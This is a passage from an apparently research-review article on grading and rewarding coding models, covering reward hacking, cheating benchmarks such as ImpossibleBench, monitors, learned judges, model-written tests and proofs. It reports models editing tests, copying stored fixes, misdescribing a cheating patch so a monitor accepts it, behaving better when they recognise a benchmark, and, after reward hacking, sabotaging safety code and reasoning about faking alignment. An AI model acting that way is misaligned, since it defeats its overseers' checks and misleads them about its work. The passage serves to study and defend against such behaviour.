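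One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write somewhere else, the warning will be split between two places. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the change, so the model received no credit.

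A test of the output would miss that weakness, but quality grading can produce false failures much like those from the pylint test. The task description doesn't tell the model how to print a warning of several lines, and another maintainer might accept code that the strict rule rejects. To limit false failures, the task writers submit a valid alternative solution and loosen the criteria if it fails. They also submit deliberately lazy solutions to find false passes.

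Cognition says FrontierCode has 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but it describes the figure in one place as a reduction in false passes compared with SWE-bench Pro and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications. The company keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, so outsiders cannot check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

Models that score similarly on ordinary tests can score very differently on FrontierCode 1.1. Pan and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 76.8% and GLM-5.2 at 74.5% on the multilingual version of SWE-bench, but at 43.0% and 24.5% on FrontierCode 1.1. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the wider gap may partly reflect harder problems.

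Scores have risen on this benchmark too. On version 1.1, Pan and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.7 at 38.5% and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, at 46.5%. This is evidence that progress extends beyond what unit tests capture. But a change earns points for quality only if it passes the hidden tests, so better code quality may account for only part of the gains.

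## What happens when models learn to exploit the tests

A wrong program can pass because the tests happen to miss its mistakes. A model can also earn a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called reward hacking. Asked to repair a bug, for example, it might write code that detects the test and returns the expected answer, or it might find the human repair and copy it.

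### How training finds a weak spot

A test that looks reliable when people check it can become unreliable once a model trains on it. If a model takes a certain shortcut once in 100,000 attempts, a person who reads 100 attempts has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. In a training run of 786,432 attempts, the size of Li and colleagues' run on short puzzles, the shortcut would appear about eight times.

Because GRPO weights the rarer result more heavily, a shortcut that is the only pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65. The seven honest attempts each get −0.38, even if one was a single line away from a correct repair. If one honest attempt also passes, it and the shortcut both get +1.73, because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass.

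A simplified calculation shows how fast a shortcut can spread. It assumes that the shortcut always passes the tests and that honest attempts pass with probability h, which stays constant because the trainer keeps supplying new tasks. If each round of training makes the model take the shortcut as often as it appeared among that round's passing attempts, the odds of taking it grow by a factor of 1/h per round.

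| Share of attempts that use the shortcut | Honest attempts pass 20% of the time | Honest attempts pass 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 5% | 34% |
| After two rounds | 20% | 96% |
| After three rounds | 56% | over 99% |

Real updates are much smaller, so the same change takes many more steps. But the comparison adds another reason why weak tests do the most harm on hard tasks. When honest attempts are rarely rewarded, training reinforces little besides the shortcut.

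A shortcut also has to appear often enough for training to reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied whether GRPO teaches an agent to switch to a new action after its own failures. The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with that action. The agent kept its old habit when this number was below a threshold, while above it the new action spread to other rules of the game. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. If shortcuts behave in the same way, a single training run in which the model learns no shortcut is weak evidence that a set of tasks is safe.

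*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) measured how often a real coding model appeared to exploit its tests. After RL without monitoring, the model passed the tests in 68.8% of its attempts, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. But about 40% of those passes involved a suspected shortcut, as did more than half of the passes on SWE-bench Verified. During training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of tasks the model solved without shortcuts fell sharply.

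### What the shortcuts look like

Shortcuts in coding fall into three broad groups. A model can fit its code to the tests it has seen, so that the program works only for those inputs. It can interfere with the tests or the software that runs them. Or it can look for the reference answer in the project's history, elsewhere on the computer or on the internet.

The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to look for these behaviors in its model's attempts at training tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Overall, the model passed 60.0% of the time.

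| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the change with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix from outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

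Most of these behaviors were associated with a lower pass rate, which suggests that the precautions had made them less effective. Retrieving a stored solution still worked. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much each behavior helps, because a model may try a shortcut only after honest work has failed, when the task is probably hard. If every honest attempt at a task fails, training will reinforce even a shortcut that seldom works.

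### How often models cheat

Reward hacking is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a reviewer has to decide whether each passing solution was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. It alters the tests in existing tasks so that they contradict the written description. One task asks for a function that counts certain numbers in a range, and for the range 10 to 20 the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if it finds a mistake in them, so any pass counts as cheating.

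GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench when one test expected a wrong result. It cheated on only 2.9% of contest problems with the same kind of error. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude models mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that gave different answers depending on how the tests called it.

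These rates were measured under conditions that encouraged exploiting the tests more than everyday work does. The models could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models and settings than for estimating how much of an ordinary SWE-bench score comes from exploiting the tests.

Developers run similar tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from a digest of Anthropic's system card, *Reward Hacking*. The latest figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post about an unfinished benchmark of situations meant to elicit cheating.

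| Test | Model | Cheating rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory tests, 2025 | GPT-5 | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Same | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Tempting situations, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% | peralice |
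| Same | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% | peralice |

Only rates from the same test are comparable. In the table, each of Anthropic's newer models did better than its predecessor. Developers' own numbers can also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task results in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 several months after publishing it.

Other tests from 2026 don't fit a steady decline. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) reported record cheating by the model on 200 repairs of security flaws, a test run for the security company Endor Labs. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the count as 38 confirmed cases. Snorkel AI (2026), which also makes benchmarks, found signs in 49% of trials that Claude Fable 5 recognized it was taking a benchmark, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Those signs often came with a search for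 an existing solution.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult tasks in a sandbox with no internet access and no trace of the human-written fix. Nearly every model still tried to find the fix, mostly on the hardest tasks. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The two results may be compatible, because Gui counted attempts to cheat and Zhong and colleagues counted successes. Passing a contradictory test in a large project takes some understanding of the code, which is easier to get when the original task was easy.

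### When cheating affects other behavior

A model that learns to fool a grader may learn something that extends beyond coding. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They first told a model about ways to exploit graders, either in its instructions or by training it on artificial documents that described them. They then trained it with RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited.

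The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on every test of misaligned behavior, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried in 12% of trials to sabotage the work in a way that would make reward hacking harder to detect. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

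The researchers removed most of this effect by adding a line to the training instructions to tell the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable there. They call this inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misaligned behavior on other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers argue that a model that cheats against instructions also learns to act like an agent that breaks rules, while a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn this.

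The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied knowledge of how to exploit them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an independent replication on programming-contest tasks, defends supplying this knowledge because descriptions of reward hacking could easily get into ordinary training data, and may have already. It reproduced only some of the effect. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) applied both versions of the design to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It trained them with a grader that had a known weakness and checked the same programs with a strict grader, which is a simple way to tell real gains from false ones.

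Similar concerns have come up with production models. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks, describes joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favor what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for as RL continued. In September 2026, Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and couldn't find a single root cause. Biased reasoning had become less common across its models over time, but its pre-release tests hadn't shown misalignment this severe. It has since added a security exercise with no permitted solution, much like an impossible coding task.

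### Measuring what makes a trait spread

To prevent such effects, a developer needs to know why a behavior is becoming more common. A shortcut may spread because it earns rewards itself, or because it tends to appear alongside something else that does. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, covers both cases:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / w̄

z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training reproduces the attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when training reproduces attempts with the trait more than others. In the earlier example with a 20% honest success rate, the covariance is 0.0079 and the average is 0.208, so the shortcut's frequency rises by 3.8 percentage points in one round, from 1% to 4.8%.

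*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on simulated GRPO training. The reward depended on the quality of an answer, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait still spread, and the equation tracked its rise closely, though the trait's frequency couldn't change if no attempt showed it. A developer could therefore reinforce a bad habit without rewarding it directly, for example if a model's most careful repairs tended to come from attempts in which it read the grading code.

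In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test explanations that they have so far mostly argued about in words. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed the framework with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several RL pipelines. The aim is to find which pressures favor misaligned behavior and fix those, not just penalize the behavior afterwards.

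### Countermeasures and how well they work

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but scores on the original, solvable tasks also fell because the agents had lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores. For grading, the researchers put back the original versions of any tests the model had altered. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't stop a model from writing code to suit the tests it had read.

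A trainer can run the final check in a separate copy of the project so that the agent can't alter the grading software. The trainer can also remove stored answers from the sandbox. Pan and colleagues describe a process Cognition uses to harden tasks against reward hacking before training its SWE models. This work is slow, and one founder told Barber and Denain that a robust grader takes "many many iterations". In the Qwen Team's results, altering the grader no longer seemed to help the model after hardening, but the model still found some stored solutions that nobody had anticipated.

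**Filtering out bad tasks.** The Qwen Team built an AI judge that explores each task and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Training on the tasks it approved improved a model's scores on SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench, but barely changed its score on SWE-bench Verified. The judge was much worse at telling whether tests matched the instructions than whether the instructions were clear. Filtering mainly removes tasks whose tests are wrong by accident, but it also removes tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

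Tests check only the final code, so the Qwen Team added a monitor that checks the commands, files and network connections used during each attempt. If the monitor finds a known shortcut, the model receives a penalty. An AI reviewer regularly reads new attempts and adds any new shortcuts to those the monitor looks for. The table gives averages for the three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | RL without monitor | RL with monitor |
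|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitored model's ordinary benchmark score was almost eight points lower, but its share of clean solutions was 20 points higher. A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the worse model. The increase in clean solutions also suggests that cheating had taken the place of learning in the unmonitored model, since both were trained on the same kind of reward.

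This result is weakened by the use of the same kind of monitor both to train the model and to measure the improvement, since any shortcut the monitor misses counts as a clean pass. Zhong and colleagues found that such misses can be common, with their AI monitors catching 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the task was to stop Django's database code from relying on outdated setting names, but the test had been altered to require the opposite. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and described its change as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted that explanation.

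How often models cheat depends partly on their instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions only told it not to change the tests. When they told it to stop and report flawed tests, its rate fell to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. Similar changes helped much less on SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. Letting models end the task by asking for human help was more effective there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

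Strict instructions forbid cheating and inoculation prompting permits it because they solve different problems. A user wants the model not to cheat on the task at hand. A trainer who can't rule out cheating wants to limit what else the model learns from it. Permitting the cheating does this, but doesn't stop it.

### Why falling rates haven't ended the problem

Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task, even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year. Both can be true because a released model has been through training meant to reduce cheating, while task builders have to worry about what a model will find during hundreds of thousands of attempts. A shortcut that a released model takes once in a thousand attempts is a minor nuisance to users, but in the next training run it would appear often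 enough to be reinforced. Stronger models can also find weaknesses that weaker ones missed.

Some of the decline may also come from models recognizing tests. On one of peralice's tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed Claude Fable 5.1's rate, from 57% to 53%. Claude Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader in a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and peralice judged that it does this about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. These are quick experiments on a few tasks, and peralice calls them tentative, but they suggest that models have improved most at avoiding obvious traps, while the flaws that matter in training are usually ones nobody has noticed.

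## Combining tests with learned judges, rubrics and proofs

A monitor that catches shortcuts removes some false passes, but it can't assess qualities the tests don't measure, such as whether code is readable or whether an agent worked sensibly. Developers therefore combine test results with other scores, many of which come from a learned judge, a language model that grades code without running it. Researchers also call such a judge an execution-free verifier or, when they train with its scores, a reward model.

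### Four ways to combine the scores

Let t be 1 if a patch (a proposed code change) passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Let q be the judge's score, between 0 and 1, and let R be the final reward.

1. The tests act as a gate: R = t · q. A failing patch earns nothing, however highly the judge scores it. Masud and colleagues describe one such method, Posterior-GRPO, which counts the judge's score only if the code runs successfully.
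2. The trainer adds the two scores: R = w · t + (1 − w) · q, where w is the weight of the tests.
3. The judge only ranks the patches that pass: R = t · (1 + b) / m, where m is the number of passing patches in the group and b is the number of those with a lower judge's score.
4. The judge decides alone, where no test can run: R = q.

Suppose a model writes four patches for the Django username bug. Patch A corrects the pattern in both validators. Patch B leaves the patterns alone and adds a clumsy but working check to each validator. Patch C corrects only one validator, but the code is neat and the judge misses the omission. Patch D rejects every username.

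| Patch | Tests | Judge's score | Gate | Sum, w = 0.3 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Ranking | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | pass | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | fail | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| D | fail | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

The judge alone ranks the broken patch C first. The weighted sum with a test weight w of 0.3 still ranks C above the working patch B. If w is 0.5 or more, a failing patch can't rank above a passing one, because a passing patch scores at least w and a failing one at most 1 − w.

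The gate and the ranking put A and B in the same order but train the model differently. Under the gate, the group's average reward is 0.25, so B's advantage in GRPO is −0.15, and training moves the model slightly away from a repair that works. Under the ranking, B's advantage is +0.30, so training moves the model toward that repair.

### Choosing among finished patches

The simplest experiments use judges without any training. A model writes several patches for each task, and researchers compare how often different methods pick one that passes the official tests.

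*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. At least one attempt was correct on 64.4% of the tasks, so no method of choosing among the attempts could score higher. Choosing with tests written by another model solved 43.7% of the tasks, choosing with a learned judge solved 42.8%, and combining the two solved 51.0%.

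Tests and learned judges have different weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the model-written tests distinguished top-ranked correct patches from top-ranked incorrect ones. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The judge gives finer scores, but it relies partly on what the agent wrote about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a judge on the final patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case where the judge approved a wrong patch, it gave the most attention to passages where the agent declared success, such as "Great! The fix works."

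Their combined method first keeps the n patches with the highest judge's scores, then ranks these by

score = number of tests passed + q

Since q is between 0 and 1, it only breaks ties. Here the judge filters the patches first, and test results determine which remaining patch is chosen, the reverse of a normal gate. Without the judge's filtering, the result was 49.8%.

A rubric, a written list of criteria, can make a judge more precise. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore each project and write a rubric for the task. The criteria cover whether the patch meets the request, changes only what it needs to, avoids weakening tests and should run correctly. A judge then marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the patch's score is

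S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where the weight wᵢ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the criterion's importance. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They compared ways of choosing among 16 patches by the model Qwen3-Coder-30B for each task in SWE-bench Verified.

| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 49.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 50.2% |
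| Judge with a rubric | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 65.6% |

The judge received only the task, the rubric and the patch, so an agent's claims of success couldn't affect the score. But rubrics can also be wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, such as those pointing out that the patch missed the root cause or a rare case. The other 46% had little value, often because the rubric required one particular solution. These objections resemble the false failures in SWE-bench.

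### Judges as a training reward

A judge that is good at choosing among patches isn't necessarily a good reward for reinforcement learning (RL). *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, compares two judges that improved the choice of patches by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. RL with the first judge improved the model steadily, while RL with the second became unstable and collapsed.

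Choosing a patch depends only on which one scores highest, while RL uses every score. A reward model for RL therefore has to separate correct attempts from wrong ones across the full range of scores. It should also be well calibrated, so that about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. The second judge was worse at separating correct attempts from wrong ones and was less well calibrated.

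Shum and colleagues then trained a better judge, SWE-RM, and used it for RL with the reward

R = 1 + q if the patch passes the tests, q if it fails, and q − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

For finished patches, this is the equal-weight sum multiplied by two, so a failing patch can't outscore a passing one. The combined reward brought the model to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. That difference is only 15 tasks, but the combination also did best on four other benchmarks, including these three:

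| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Judge alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated judge alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The good judge nearly matched the tests on its own. But it was trained on attempts that the researchers had labelled by running tests, so its success also depends on execution feedback. Such a judge lets a trainer use old test results to help judge attempts at tasks that have no tests.

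A judge can also grade the intermediate steps, which a final test result can't do. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, had a model propose several next steps at each point in a repair. A judge picked the best one using four equally weighted criteria: following a sound workflow, gaining information, planning and avoiding errors. The researchers kept the finished attempt only if it passed the tests, then fine-tuned the model on 500 such attempts.

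Before this training, the model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on attempts filtered by tests alone raised this to 36.6%. The score was 39.3% with the judge choosing among three steps and 42.6% with it choosing among five. The trained agent also needed fewer steps, an average of 32.0 instead of 35.2. This was supervised fine-tuning, not RL, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model trained against the judge for thousands of updates.

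In a second experiment, the judge helped even though its model was weaker at programming than the one being trained, solving 43% of the tasks compared with 48.0%. Training with the judge raised the score to 50.6%, while training with tests alone lowered it to 46.8%. Huang and colleagues attribute that drop to ordinary fluctuation, so the gain of 2.6 points could also be partly chance. The judge was also given the human repair, which makes checking much easier than it would be on a new problem.

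### Bias and gaming

The main objection to learned judges is that they bring back the problems that automatic tests were adopted to avoid. A judge can give higher scores to confident wording or a familiar style, and a model trained on those scores may learn to exploit these biases.

A learned judge's accuracy depends heavily on how close the wrong programs are to being right. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) used RL to train judges to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. They ran every program beforehand to find out which was correct. Random guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. The figures below are for their best judge, which has 14 billion parameters and reasons at length before it answers.

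| Programs to compare | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 88.0% |
| Written by stronger models | 83.7% |
| Altered to mislead the judge | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of the tests | 66.8% |

The judge stayed accurate against stronger programmers and deliberate tricks. It did much worse on programs that were nearly right, which a coding model will produce more often as it improves. A judge of the same size without long reasoning chose correctly in only 44.2% of those comparisons. Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't use their judges to train a coding model, so the study measures accuracy but not resistance to gaming during training.

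A judge tuned on a few examples can seem more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. The paper also describes an automatic optimizer that gamed the judge by rewriting an agent's instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of the judge's favored terms. The scores rose even though the added text was meaningless.

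A second judge may not catch the first one's mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures reward hacking in machine-learning tasks, two judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of cases, most of them chosen for their difficulty. The two judges agreed on 23 of these cases, but their shared verdict matched the human label in only 18 of the 23.

GRPO can turn a small bias in the judge's scores into a strong training signal. If all eight patches in a group pass the tests, only the judge's scores distinguish them. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores between 0.80 and 0.82 count as much as scores between 0.2 and 0.9. A gate or a ranking prevents the judge from rewarding failing code, but a model can still learn to write passing code that exploits the judge's biases.

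The training experiments only partly address the objection. They show that a good judge can raise scores by several points when tests remain part of the reward, though a poor judge can ruin training. The strongest reason to add a judge would be that maintainers accept more of the resulting code, but the experiments don't establish whether they would, because success is measured mainly by whether patches pass tests.

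### Tests written by models

A model can write tests for a program instead of grading it directly. Running the tests gives a definite result, but the tests may be wrong.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such tests are useful. Suppose a correct program always passes correct tests and always fails wrong ones. Then the average advantage of a correct program over a wrong one, per test, is

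μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)c

where p is the share of generated tests that are correct, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and c is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If μ is positive, adding more tests makes it almost certain that correct programs come out ahead. If μ is negative, adding more tests makes the choice worse.

Tests can help identify correct programs even when most of the tests are wrong. Suppose only 30% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 36.5% of the correct tests and 9.1% of the wrong ones. If correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one, their overall pass rate is about 13 percentage points higher than that of wrong programs. The wrong tests do little harm here because nearly every program fails them. But if the tests and the programs share a misunderstanding, wrong programs will often pass wrong tests.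 If they pass 50% of them, their overall pass rate is about 16 points higher than that of correct programs.

The training method CURE teaches one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 of each, and the trainer runs every program against every test. A test that passes all the correct programs earns one point for each wrong program it catches. A test that fails any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it lets through. Rewarding tests only for passing all the correct programs would encourage tests so easy that every program passes.

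On average across five benchmarks and two model sizes, CURE raised the accuracy of tests by 37.8 points and the accuracy of single programs by 5.3 points. When the model chose among 16 programs using 16 of its own tests, accuracy rose by 9.0 points. CURE doesn't need reference solutions, but it needs trusted tests during training to establish which programs are correct. In another experiment, tests from a trained CURE model replaced the trusted tests as the reward for another model, which improved about as much.

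A test writer can also learn to avoid difficult cases. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, found that a reward proportional to branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run, led their model to test mostly the ordinary ones. They replaced it with

R = (exp(αv) − 1) / (exp(α) − 1)

where v is the coverage and α controls how steeply the reward rises. With α = 3, covering half of the branches earns only 18% of the full reward, and the last tenth earns 27%.

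An agent repairing a repository can make the same error in its fix and in the test it writes to check that fix. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that appears only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this case may repair the function for non-empty lists, write a test with a non-empty list and conclude that the bug is gone.

Their system uses one agent to write the test and another to repair the code. The test agent sees the bug report and the original code but not the repair, and its test must fail on the original code. The system then freezes the test, and the repair agent can revise its patch up to five times. Both agents use the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with different tests.

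| Source of the tests | Original repair agent | Repair agent after RL |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Bad tests lowered the original agent's score by 3.9 points compared with using no tests. Only 22.2% of the original test agent's attempts produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the human repair. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's examples raised this to 39.6%, and RL raised it to 62.2%. To earn the full RL reward, a test also had to classify up to eight other patches correctly.

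The trained pair's 72.6% is one of the strongest results for model-written tests, and the pair used no stronger model during evaluation. The whole system gained 11.4 points, but 7.1 of those points came from training the repair agent and appeared even without tests. The system also used more computation than the original agent. Separate agents don't fully prevent shared errors, because Tao and colleagues built both from the same model, and both can misread the same bug report.

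Generated tests can also cover too little of a task. When GPT-5.6-sol wrote both the tests and the repairs, its score rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro tasks often require several changes in behavior, while each generated test covers only one. Official tests raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 73.4%, so better feedback could have helped.

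*RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the quality of tests without running them. The model reads the code and a new test, then predicts whether the test will run, cover more code and catch more deliberately planted bugs. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of its positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was 0.69. A model this accurate could save time by discarding poor tests early, but it would make many mistakes if it were the only source of reward.

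### Rewarding speed

When a program's purpose is to run fast, its running time measures success directly and separates programs that all pass the tests. A fast wrong program is useless, so the tests should still act as a gate. One possible reward is

R = t · (1 + v) / 2

where v is a speed score between 0 and 1. A slow correct program then earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a study from Meta and two French research institutions, reports that simply adding running time to the reward works badly. The trained models' programs were barely faster, and more of them could fail. Measurement noise is one cause, because GRPO would treat even a 1% variation in measured times among equally fast programs as a real difference.

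The researchers built larger tests that make differences in speed easier to see, calibrated the sandbox and adapted GRPO to noisy rewards. On their benchmark, the share of single attempts that met a strict "top 50%" standard rose from 18.0% to 31.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.7% to 50.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Running time can therefore work as a reward, but it requires much more careful measurement than a pass/fail test.

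### Proofs and weak specifications

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which tests can't. But it only shows that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do, so a proof based on a weak specification guarantees little.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that returns the largest number in a list. The weakest possible specification is "true", which every program satisfies. A more plausible one requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The function meets this specification, and a proof checker will confirm it. But for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the specification also allows 100. It should also require the result to be in the list.

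SpecRL trains models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It runs each program to get real outputs, then changes them into wrong ones that a good specification should reject. The reward has four parts:

R = 0.05 (readable code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (proof succeeds) + 0.50 × share of wrong outputs rejected

Each part of the score counts only if the earlier parts succeed. A specification that passes the proof checker and rejects one of four wrong outputs scores 0.625, and one that rejects three scores 0.875. A specification that is always satisfied, such as "true", scores zero.

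In tests on a small model, the rewards for a successful proof and for rejecting wrong outputs were both necessary. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the average share rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for a successful proof, that share rose to 29.4%, but the model could prove fewer specifications than before RL. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, proved only 10.4% of its specifications on the main benchmark in a single attempt, close to GPT-5.1's 11.1%.

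SpecRL also takes the existing program as the standard. A specification that accurately described Django's old username validator would allow a line break at the end of a username, so the proof would succeed and the bug would remain. Proofs can be used to reward correct code only if the specification expresses what people want, independently of what the code does.

Some useful properties are much easier to specify. A proof of memory safety, for example, shows that a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas it is allowed to use. Properties like this could serve as rewards for many programs, because memory safety means much the same thing in each. Proving that a validator accepts the right usernames would still require someone to state which usernames are right.

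## Whether training on code improves other abilities

Tests, judges and proofs all reward better code. Execution feedback matters well beyond programming if what a model learns from them also improves its other work. If little carries over, coding scores are a poor guide to progress elsewhere, as the measurement view predicts.

People often merge three questions here: whether code in the pretraining data helps a model reason, whether reinforcement learning (RL) on code helps with other reasoning, such as mathematics, and whether training coding agents with RL helps with other work that uses tools, such as customer support. Only the RL experiments can provide evidence about execution feedback, because pretraining on code doesn't involve running programs.

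### What might carry over

A model that learns to program by trial and error could pick up several habits that are useful outside programming, and each should improve different abilities.

| What the model may learn | Where gains should appear |
|---|---|
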